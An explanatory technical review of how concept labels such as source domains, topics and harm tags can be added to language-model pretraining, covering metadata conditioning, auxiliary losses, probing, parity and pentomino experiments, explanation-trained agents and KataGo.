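# Concept Labels in Pretraining: Their Effects on Data Efficiency, Internal Representations and Values

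## What a concept label is and how it can enter pretraining

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it processes huge amounts of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. The text comes from web pages, books and code, usually with no note of who wrote a passage, what it is about or whether it is good. A concept label is an annotation that marks a piece of training data as having some property. People can name the property in advance ("medical", "harmful"), or a program can find it, for instance by analysing the internal activity of another model.

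Some researchers add concept labels to pretraining so that a model can learn as much from less text. Others want to be able to inspect the model's internal workings, or hope that including labels for good and bad conduct early in training will make it behave better later.

### Pretraining on one document

Take a short invented web page:

> Never mix bleach with ammonia. The two react to give off chloramine gas, which can damage your lungs.

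A household safety passage from a fire department's website could carry a source label (the department's domain name), a topic label (household safety) and a harm label (not harmful). Assigning the harm label takes some judgement, since the chemical fact in the passage would also appear in a poisoner's instructions.

Standard pretraining uses none of the three. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training penalises it for giving the actual next token a low one. In the form that Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, give, the penalty, or loss, for a document of tokens x₁ to x_T is

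L_main = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

If the model gives "ammonia" a probability of 0.5 after "Never mix bleach with", that position adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. After each batch of documents, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss would change with each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). It then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

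The model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The hidden state at "gas" has to carry whatever the later layers need to continue the sentence. It may well carry the fact that this is a safety warning, since warnings and recipes continue differently. A model can often infer what a label would have supplied, so a label is useful only if it helps beyond that.

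Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good answers) and preference training (training on judgements of which answer is better). Post-training routinely uses human judgements. Concept labels introduce some of that information earlier, during pretraining, while the model is still forming its basic representations.

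### Five routes for a label

In metadata conditioning, the developer puts the label in front of the document as context and leaves the label's own tokens out of the loss. The model then learns p(x | m), the probability of the text x given the label m, instead of p(x). For example, putting the fire department's name first makes the opening "Never mix bleach" more probable. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training. They dropped the names for the last 10%, a cooldown, because a model trained only with labels does worse without them.

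**Prediction target.** Here the model gets the bare document and must produce the label. Its loss becomes

L = L_main + λ·L_aux,

where L_aux, the auxiliary loss, is −log P(m | x), and the weight λ sets how much the label counts. With a main loss of 2.8, an auxiliary loss of 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the total is 3.4. The developer can attach a separate output for the label, or simply write it after the text and train on it like any other token, as Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, do. An appended label of this sort needs no explicit λ, but it has an implicit one. If every token counts equally, three label tokens after a thousand-token document supply about 0.3% of the terms in the loss.

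Information can affect a model differently when it is given as context than when it is given as a target. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) demonstrates this with a small problem. A network had to learn a function of A + B from coded versions of A and B, and a related function of A − B was available as extra information. Adding this information as an input left the average error over 50 trials almost unchanged, at 0.0647 against 0.0648 without it. Adding it as an output lowered the error to 0.0631, a small but statistically significant gain. The extra input didn't help because it was uncorrelated with the answer. To predict the extra output, however, the network had to decode A and B properly, which the main task also required.

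The developer can also build the concepts into the model as a **bottleneck**, a layer that every prediction must pass through and in which each unit stands for one label. On the bleach page, the "household safety" unit should have a high value and the "cookery" unit a low one, and the next-token probabilities depend on those values. Changing a unit's value by hand changes the output, which is one form of steering. Steerling-8B, a language model trained on 33,732 labelled concepts, has such a layer.

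**Weight updates.** A label can stay out of both the input and the loss and still decide which weights a document may change. If θᵢ is one weight and η the size of the training step, the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·rᵢ(m)·∂L/∂θᵢ,

where rᵢ(m) is 1 if documents with label m may change that weight and 0 if they may not. A developer might let harmful documents update only one block of the network and delete that block afterwards. Gradient routing, the name of this method, uses labels to choose where in a network a concept is stored.

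**Data selection.** The simplest use of a label is to decide whether to keep or discard a document. Fan and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, was built this way. A large language model scored 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, a simple regression model learned to predict those scores, and only documents whose predicted scores rounded to 3 or more were kept. The model being pretrained can't learn from discarded documents, even useful ones. A crude harm filter that reacts to "chloramine gas" would remove safety warnings about the gas along with instructions for poisoning someone with it.

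The same label can enter pretraining by several routes at once. Fan and colleagues prepended quality scores to the documents in FineWeb-Edu as context, after the same scores had been used to filter the dataset. Any gain from adding the scores as context is therefore in addition to the gain from filtering.

### Counting the tokens saved

Labels could change how fast a model learns, how it represents what it has learned, and how it behaves. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

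The usual measure of speed is the token saving, the fraction of a standard run's training tokens that a method can do without and still reach the same score. If a standard run scores 50 on a set of tests after 100 billion tokens and a run with labels scores 50 after 80 billion, the token saving is 1 − 80/100, or 20%.

The measured token saving can depend heavily on the choice of score. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with source labels on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 on ten tasks, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, which is a saving of 33%. But the labels saved no tokens when judged by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts held-out text (lower is better). The labelled model scored 13.3, while standard models scored 13.2 with 160 billion tokens and 12.9 with 240 billion.

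A small difference in score can also produce a large difference in the estimated token saving. In the same experiment, 80 billion extra tokens raised the standard model's average by only one point, from 55.7 to 56.7. If the labelled model had scored half a point lower, it would have matched a standard run of roughly 200 billion tokens, and the saving would have been 20%. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, though they argue variation between runs should be low.

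A token count leaves out some of the computation. Suppose the model in the invented run has one billion weights, the method adds layers that need 5% more computation, the labels make the sequences 2% longer, and a classifier with 100 million weights produces the labels. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running a model without training it takes about two.

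| Cost (invented figures) | Share of the standard run |
|---|---|
| 80 billion document tokens | 80% |
| Extra layers | 4% |
| Longer sequences | 1.7% |
| Annotation by the small classifier | 2.7% |
| Total | about 88% |

The 20% saving has shrunk to about 12%. If a language model with eight billion parameters reads all the documents and writes the labels instead, annotation alone takes 213% of the compute of the standard run, and annotation and training together take about three times as much as the standard run. Fan and colleagues used a model of this size to write topic labels for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Annotation adds proportionally much less compute when a developer reuses the labels for a larger model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, it comes to about 3% of a standard run. Source labels take even less compute, since web crawls already record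 the address of every page.

A training method can use more tokens but less computation. In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) averaged neighbouring tokens together for the first part of training, so that each step covered more text. Their largest model trained on 2 trillion tokens in 4,768 GPU-hours and reached a slightly lower loss than a standard model trained on 1.05 trillion tokens in 12,311 GPU-hours. The method therefore used nearly twice as many tokens but about 60% fewer GPU-hours. Auxiliary losses tend to have the opposite drawback because, as Peng and colleagues point out, they add parameters and a loss term without increasing the number of tokens processed per unit of computation.

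### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers most often study what a model represents with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. Fan and colleagues took 5,000 documents from each of three quality levels and recorded the hidden state at the hundredth token of each document. They trained a small network to predict the quality level from 90% of these hidden states and tested it on the rest. If a probe succeeds on documents it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain the information it was trained to predict.

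Recovering information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' sentence representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned by an earlier model. When the models started from random word representations instead, accuracy fell to around 60%, which is still above chance.

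A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign labels to words at random and see how well the probe learns them. If it does as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones shows little about the concept.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and checking whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a nine-billion-parameter model told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They took an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features from a large set. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features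 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

A failed probe also does not prove that a part of the network is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At some places in the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet swapping in other activations changed the answer.

This matters more than usual for concept labels, because training on a label can produce the probe result almost on its own. A model trained to predict "household safety" at the end of a page has to make that topic readable from its hidden states by that point, so a good probe score for the topic shows that the training worked as designed. It would be more informative to find that unlabelled concepts had also become easier to read, or that removing the topic from the hidden states made the model worse at continuing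 the text.

### Behaviour with and without the label

"Behaviour" can refer to two different effects. One is steering, in which a developer puts a label in the prompt to get a different kind of text. For example, Gao and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's domain name. Steering is useful to whoever writes the prompt, but it lasts only as long as the label is there.

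A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, and researchers test for it without supplying the label. If someone asks the finished assistant how to fill a neighbour's flat with chloramine gas, knowing how to tell harmful text from harmless text is relevant but doesn't determine whether the model will refuse. The same knowledge would help it write harmful text on demand. Post-training also shapes how the model responds to such requests, so researchers can credit a pretraining label with a disposition only if models trained with and without the label still respond differently after the same post-training.

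### Hints against the bitter lesson

There were reasons to expect labels to help long before large language models. Caruana argued that examples alone never determine what a network learns, because many internal representations fit the training data and the network needs some bias towards one of them. Extra tasks from the same domain supply that bias, since a layer shared by several related tasks will tend towards features useful to all of them. The main task can also "eavesdrop" on an extra one. A feature that is hard to learn from the main task may be easy to learn from the extra task, and once it is in the shared layer, the main task can use it.

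In Caruana's simulated driving problem, a network that also learned eight extra facts about the road, such as the position of its edges, had 16% less steering error than the best network trained on the same images for steering alone. The advantage vanished when Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the images, so it had come from the information in the labels rather than from having more outputs. On a medical problem with a few hundred training cases, a simpler learning method needed about 33% less data with the extra tasks than without them, the same saving that Gao and colleagues reported for a language model 28 years later.

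*A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) describes learning as a search through possible functions for the right one. A hint is any known property of the right function. It defines a subset of functions that contains the target, so the learner can ignore all the others. The method adds the errors on the examples and on each hint, with a weight for each, which is an early form of L_main + λ·L_aux. In a later article, Abu-Mostafa (1995) compared hints to the early questions in a game of twenty questions. He also reported that giving a currency-trading network a random hint made no difference, while a false hint quickly made it worse. On this account, mislabelled data could harm a model as well as waste money.

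*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known reason to expect the opposite. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their knowledge of the problem, and each time general methods that could use more computation overtook their systems. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but says it later plateaus and can even hold back further progress. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build systems that can discover such things instead of building in their own discoveries.

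Sutton's essay does not discuss concept labels, but its argument counts against some kinds more than others. A fixed list of concepts that every prediction must pass through is close to what the essay warns against. A domain name in front of a document constrains the model very little, since the model can ignore it. Labels that a program finds inside another model are themselves learned, and they improve as models do.

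Both views would predict a gain from labels at one modest scale. Caruana's gains came from small networks with few examples, which is where Sutton would expect human knowledge to help. The views differ on what happens to the token saving when the same labels go into larger models with more data. A language model has trillions of tokens, and predicting them already forces it to learn about sources, topics and much else. On Sutton's view, the saving should shrink towards zero or turn negative. If it holds steady or grows, the bitter lesson does not apply to that kind of label.

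## Tasks that networks learn only when intermediate concepts are labelled

The largest gains from concept labels come from small artificial tasks and from games. On some of these tasks, a network trained only on final answers never does better than guessing, but the same network solves the task almost perfectly when it is also given labels for the intermediate steps. A program produced the labels in all of these experiments, so they contained no mistakes and cost almost nothing.

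### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

The clearest example is parity. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer depends on a fixed set of k of them. The answer is +1 if an even number of those k bits are 1 and −1 if an odd number are. The network has to learn from examples which bits matter.

Suppose the answer depends only on the 2nd, 5th and 7th of 30 bits. A network that had found the 2nd and 5th would still have to guess, because the 7th bit is 1 half the time and reverses the answer when it is. The same is true of every other incomplete set. Finding only some of the bits therefore does not lower the loss, so gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, has no partial improvement to follow.

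Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on how much the gradient can depend on the hidden bits. Write χ_S(x) for the parity of the bits in a subset S. For two different subsets S and T,

E[χ_S(x)·χ_T(x)] = 0,

where E is the average over all inputs. Bits in both subsets cancel out, and a bit in only one of them is as likely to multiply the product by +1 as by −1. The 2^d possible parities are therefore all uncorrelated with one another. Now let p(x) be the network's output, and train the network with the squared loss ½(p(x) − χ_S(x))². The gradient is

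E[p(x)·∇p(x)] − E[χ_S(x)·∇p(x)],

where ∇p(x) is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The hidden subset appears only in the second term, which is the correlation between the right answer and ∇p(x). Nothing can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions at once. If G² is the average squared length of ∇p(x), the squared lengths of the second term for all 2^d subsets add up to at most G², so their average is at most G²/2^d. With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion. The gradient is then practically the same whichever bits count, and a deeper or wider network does not help. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried it, a network with one hidden layer made no progress beyond guessing at around 30 bits.

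The examples contain enough information to determine the hidden bits, but gradient descent can't recover them. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that solving a system of linear equations recovers the bits efficiently if all the answers are correct.

The bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, but real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, so the bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. Ordinary networks still tend to fail, and not only because the subset is unknown. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a network with one hidden layer,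 trained by a slightly perturbed form of gradient descent, learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a minimum size, including the parity of all the bits, where there is no subset to find.

### A chain of two-bit problems

When partial parities are labelled, a network can lower its loss by learning only part of the task. Suppose the answer is the parity of the 2nd, 5th, 7th and 11th bits. One label gives the parity of the 2nd and 5th, another gives the parity of the 7th and 11th, and the answer is the product of the two labels. Each step then depends on only two earlier values. With 32 input bits, there are 496 pairs that a first label could refer to, compared with about 600 million ways to choose 16 hidden bits.

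*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that intermediate labels can make such a task learnable. In the task it studied, the answer depends on half of the d input bits. For 32 bits, the training sequence consists of the input, eight labels for pairs, four for groups of four, two for groups of eight and the final answer. The network learns to predict each label from everything before it, so the groups' labels work like appended labels. During training the earlier labels are always correct, but at test time the network gets only the input and has to build on its own predictions.

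The theorem is about a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state forward. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average error is below ε after roughly

((φ + log(1/δ)) / ε)²

updates of stochastic gradient descent, where φ measures how complicated the individual steps are. With the labels, φ grows in proportion to d, so doubling the number of bits roughly quadruples the training needed. Without them, φ grows exponentially and the guarantee is worthless.

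Each label must depend on a small number of earlier symbols, and that number can't grow with the size of the problem, because φ is exponential in it. The rule connecting the label to those symbols must be simple (for a two-bit parity, a polynomial of degree two is enough). The number of labels may grow only polynomially with d, and the network has to be wide enough. Errors can accumulate at test time, but the final error is at most the sum of the errors at the separate steps. For 15 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, the final error is at most 1.5%.

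Wies and colleagues combined their theorem with the 2017 bound to show that learning takes a polynomial number of updates with labels but an exponential number without them. The exponential result holds only for full gradient descent, for the reason above, so they also tested stochastic training on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

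Wies and colleagues also extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Any such function has a circuit of simple logic gates, and labelling the output of each gate makes the function learnable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these functions from the answers alone, so they have no equivalent of the linear equations that solve parity. But whoever writes the labels must have the circuit, and so must already know how to compute the answer. The theorem therefore shows how to teach a network a known procedure, not how to help it discover one. The method also needs many labels. For parity, the number is proportional to d, and the paper left open whether a small, fixed number would give a similar advantage.

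### Shapes in images

In an older experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, trained a network to determine whether three shapes in an image were all the same. The images were black and white, 64 × 64 pixels, and the shapes were pentominoes (shapes made of five squares), rotated and sometimes enlarged. The first part of the network processed each of 64 patches separately and output eleven numbers per patch, which the second part combined into an answer. The hint was a label for each patch, giving which of ten shapes it contained, if any.

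| Training images | Test accuracy with hints | Test accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 69.3% | 51.4% |
| 40,000 | 96.9% | 64.0% |
| 80,000 | 99.99% | 87.6% |

The network did better when trained on 40,000 images with hints than on 80,000 without them, so with hints it needed fewer than half as many images to do equally well. A standard convolutional network, decision trees and support vector machines all stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, even with 80,000 images. Methods that look for structure in the images without labels did not help either.

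The hints were necessary only at the start, to move the weights to a point from which the network could learn without them. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, the test error was still 39%. Gülçehre and Bengio then trained the network on the yes-or-no answers alone, and by the 18th pass it made no errors on the test images.

Gülçehre and Bengio thought that, without hints, training gets stuck at poor solutions it can't improve on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues disagreed about the cause. They gave a network k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. Training on the answer alone worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 updates. With an auxiliary loss for the slope of each line, 2,500 updates were enough. They measured the gradients at the start of training and found that,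 for three or more images, the useful part was tiny compared with the random variation between examples. If they are right, training on the answer alone fails because the network starts with no useful gradient to follow, and labels help by providing one.

The pentomino result is no longer good evidence that networks need hints. Ramapuram and Webb (2018) solved the task without them in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*. They used a generic network with 98.5% fewer parameters and four training techniques that had become common, including batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, and the Adam optimiser. The network's error was 1% when trained on 80,000 images, and it solved the task completely with about six times as many. Even a copy of the original network made progress when trained for more than a thousand passes. The hints had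 largely made up for weak training methods, much as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest. They still had some value when data was limited, since the hinted network's error was a hundred times lower on a training set of 80,000 images.

### Agents that predict explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. An agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward for picking the odd one out. That object is unique in one respect, such as being the only green one. In the other respects the objects match in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. After looking at three objects, an agent can't yet know which is the odd one, so it has to compare all four in every respect.

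During training, a program produced sentences about what the agent was doing. When the agent stood next to an object, the sentence described the object's colour, texture, shape and position. After the agent chose, another sentence explained why the choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences through a separate output and did not receive them as input. The auxiliary loss for this prediction had a weight of about 0.03 in the basic tasks. There were no sentences at test time.

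In a harder version, the agent first had three trials with a "magic wand" that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. Only one property earned rewards in a given episode, and the agent had to experiment to find out which before a fourth trial that counted most.

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
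| Experiments, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing among four objects gives 25%. The agents that scored 61.9% in the flat room had learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but ignored shape and texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made a simpler version in which only position and colour mattered, the explanations did not help. They helped with the features that the agents were slow to learn on their own.

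The controls are the best part of this work. Sentences chosen at random from all possible ones did not help, so the gain did not come merely from having an extra task. Sentences that were true of the objects in the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing at that moment led to much slower learning in the flat room and to none in the experiment tasks. All the agents in the flat room also had to reconstruct the whole image, which supplies far more information than a sentence, but this was not enough without explanations. Extra games in which the agent had to find, say, the red object did not help with the main task. Giving the agent the sentences as input did not help either, and when it also had to predict them, the input interfered with learning, presumably because the agent could simply copy it. Caruana's network for A + B had also benefited from extra information only when it was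 used as a target. Most of these controls used just two or three training runs each, but the differences were large.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested how explanations affect agents' behaviour, rather than how fast they learn. They trained agents in rooms where the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any one of these features earned the full reward. They then tested the agents, without explanations, in rooms where each feature pointed to a different object. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. Agents whose training explanations mentioned only shape chose by shape 87.5% of the time, and those whose explanations mentioned only texture chose by texture 86% of the time. Since the rewards were identical in all cases, the explanations determined which of the equally successful rules the agents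 usually followed in the new rooms.

This is close to what people want when they try to instil a disposition with labels, but the circumstances were favourable. Thousands of explanations named the property that made each choice right, and no later training pushed the agent towards a different rule.

### Who will own the board

Go is a far bigger problem than any of these, and there a network can learn without the labels but learns faster with them. KataGo is a Go program that starts from random play and learns from games against itself. Like its predecessor AlphaZero, it has a network that suggests moves and predicts the winner. The result of a game is a poor teaching signal because it is a single win or loss for a few hundred moves and depends partly on luck. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore had the network also predict the final score and which player would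 own each of the 361 points on a full-sized board at the end.

These predictions cover the components of the result, because the winner is whoever has more points once the second player's bonus is included. If the network wrongly expects to win because it counts on a group of stones in one corner that later dies, the result alone does not show where the mistake was. The ownership labels produce large errors in that corner and small ones elsewhere. Wu proposed as a general rule that predicting smaller events is likely to help when the target is a sum or logical combination of them, or correlates highly with them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) confirms that KataGo does not use the extra predictions in actual play and has them only to speed up training.

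To measure the effect, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each with one component missing. The version without ownership and score targets needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. After equal computation, it was 190 rating points weaker than the full version, so it would lose about three games in four. The version without another extra target, the opponent's next move, needed 1.30 times as much training. These figures are approximate and come from single runs.

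The labels took almost no extra work to produce, since they come from the final position of every game. Ownership and score targets were still helping at the end of the two days, when the program played at about the level of a human professional, and the opponent's-move target helped more late in the run than early on. This suggests that such labels don't only help weak programs. But AlphaZero had become superhuman at Go without ownership labels, using far more computation. KataGo needed roughly a fiftieth of the computation of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, but most of that improvement came from changes unrelated to labels.

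### What web text lacks

Some ordinary text contains labels for intermediate steps. A worked solution in a textbook gives the partial results between the question and the answer, and a model trained on it has to predict each one. In one experiment cited by Wies and colleagues, writing out the intermediate calculations raised a model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35% to more than 99%. Language models now routinely write such steps before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought, and most of the recent theory on intermediate supervision is about this practice.

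That theory has largely confirmed and widened the result for parity. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) uses the same tree of two-bit parities, with a loss on every step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits when a transformer works through intermediate steps, and a much less favourable one when it answers in a single pass. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* studies steps from several sources that work in different ways, which is closer to the situation on the web. Its test case is parity with some wrong answers, where solving linear equations no longer works and the best known method for learning from answers alone takes nearly exponential time. With steps from a mixture of sources, an algorithm can learn the task from close to the smallest possible number of examples.

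*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tests whether people need to write the intermediate steps. Its model produces its own intermediate tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, and learns parity in phases, starting with a few bits and adding one at a time. This worked substantially better than giving a model the same sequence of tasks without such tokens. Nobody labels the tokens, but the answers to the easier tasks are partial parities, so somebody still has to know the intermediate steps. The theory also assumes that each token has captured the previous parity perfectly.

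Unlike a step in a calculation, a topic, source or harm label on a web page does not determine what comes next. Two smaller parities determine a larger one, and the ownership of the board determines a Go result. The topic of the invented page about bleach and ammonia, "household safety", only makes some continuations more likely. The word "gas" after "chloramine" depends on chemistry and English usage, and hardly at all on the topic. In this respect a web label resembles the sentences in the control by Lampinen and colleagues that were true of the room but unconnected with what the agent was doing.

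The labels also differ in accuracy. A program that draws three pentominoes can record exactly which shapes it drew, whereas a classifier can only estimate whether a web page is harmful. Random mistakes may average out over millions of pages, but the model will learn systematic ones along with the concept. The classifier's labels also take extra work to produce, unlike the Go labels.

Perhaps most important, the main task in these experiments supplied very little to learn from. KataGo's network gets one result for a whole game, and the ownership labels add 361 targets for every position on a full-sized board. The pentomino task had 64 labels for each yes-or-no answer. In contrast, a web page of a thousand tokens already supplies a thousand targets, each a choice among tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a topic label adds only one more. Much of what the label contains is also easy to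 infer from the words on the page, and explanations made no difference to the agents when features were easy. This suggests that labels on web text could still speed up learning somewhat, but are unlikely to determine whether a network succeeds or fails, as they do for parity.

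## Source and topic tags placed before the text

Researchers first put source and topic labels before training text to control what a model would write, and later proposed that the labels might also help it learn.

### From control codes to source names

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model with 1.63 billion weights on text in which every sequence began with a control code, a short tag such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror". For one large collection of web pages, they also used each page's full address as a tag, and the model learned to use the date and domain in the address. Given an invented CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm", it wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair if the date in the address was 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron if it was 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May if it was 2018. Given an invented address containing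 "star-spotted", it wrote an astronomy story if the domain was CNN's and a story about Winona Ryder if the domain was a celebrity news site's.

The case for faster learning began with *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many facts the models stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the training text described people whose facts came up 100 times each. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the useful knowledge that the models stored by a factor of 20. Starting every useful biography with the same special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

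The models weren't told what the token meant, so they had to learn that the facts after it were the ones that came up again. Putting a unique token on the junk instead also worked. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could get the same effect by adding a domain name to every page, since a model would learn for itself which sites were worth remembering. Their experiment was a favourable case, though, because the useful and junk biographies used the same sentence templates and the token was the only easy way to tell them apart. A Wikipedia article and a page of spam differ in almost every sentence, so a model could tell them apart without a tag.

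### MeCo step by step

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real web text with a method they call Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo). For the first 90% of training, the invented page about bleach would start with a header containing "URL:" and the fire department's domain name, followed by a blank line and the text. The header can influence the hidden states of later tokens, but the loss excludes the header's own tokens because including them made the results slightly worse in preliminary runs. The final 10% of training, the cooldown, uses new documents without headers, and the learning rate continues to fall on the same schedule.

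The cooldown was essential. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with headers throughout averaged 50.3 on the ten test tasks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a standard model. On a test of common sense, it scored 37.2 instead of 64.8. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7. The exact schedule mattered less. The average was 56.8 with a 20% cooldown, 56.2 with a 30% cooldown, and 56.4 when 10% of plain documents were mixed in throughout training.

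### How solid the gain is

The 33% token saving is based on a one-point gain over a standard run of the same length, and most of that gain comes from two of the ten tasks. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Three other scores fell by about 1 to 1.5 points. OpenBookQA is also an unstable measure, since the standard model's score on it fell from 50.2 after 48 billion tokens to 46.0 at the end of training.

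The results over the course of training are more reassuring. Gao and colleagues tested both models every 16 billion tokens, giving the MeCo model a cooldown before each test. The MeCo model had a higher average score at all nine checkpoints from 32 billion tokens onwards, and its lead grew in the second half of training. By 128 billion tokens it had passed the standard model's final score, which puts the token saving at between 20% and 30%, a little less than the headline figure.

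The gain also appeared at other model sizes:

| Model size | Training tokens | Standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

On two other collections of web text, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 and 0.8 points. Each figure comes from one run. To estimate the random variation, Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of a standard run with three different sets of documents and got averages of 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. This probably understates the variation, since the three runs shared the first 90% of training. The smallest model's gain of 0.2 could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains in all six comparisons.

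The table doesn't show whether the benefit shrinks with scale, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. The gain in points neither vanishes nor clearly grows between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters, but the largest model trained on half as much text. A gain in points also doesn't measure how many tokens were saved, and only the 1.6-billion-parameter model had a longer standard run to compare with.

Perplexity did not improve, which is also odd. If the model had learned more about language and the world from source names, we would expect it to predict held-out text better. Gao and colleagues reply that perplexity is an unreliable guide to performance on tasks, citing earlier work. They also acknowledge that they don't know how the method works.

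### Random strings instead of addresses

One experiment in the paper replaced each domain name with its own random string, so all pages from Wikipedia might begin with "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The model's average score was 56.7, the same as with the real names.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Names of the most common sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 |
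| Topic of a few words, written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |

So the labels only had to show which documents belonged together, and did not need any prior meaning. The other rows suggest that fairly small groups work better, at least down to the level of single websites, but the evidence is weak because the differences are only a few tenths of a point between single runs.

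Tags can also group documents by topic instead of source. An eight-billion-parameter model read the start of every document and wrote a topic such as "technology leader biography". These topics worked about as well as domain names, but producing them took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 1,536 used to train the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Counting the annotation, the topics saved no computation at this scale.

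None of these runs grouped documents at random to test whether the tags help only if the groups reflect real differences between texts. That is very likely the case, since shuffled labels did not help Caruana's driving network and random sentences did not help Lampinen and colleagues' agents.

The random labels still had meaning for the trained model. After thousands of Wikipedia articles, a random string predicts encyclopaedic prose as well as the name "Wikipedia" does. Using random strings removes the meaning a label has before the model learns which documents follow it, such as the clue in "physicsforums" or the similarity between the names of two newspapers. Apparently the model could do without those clues because the documents themselves supplied the information.

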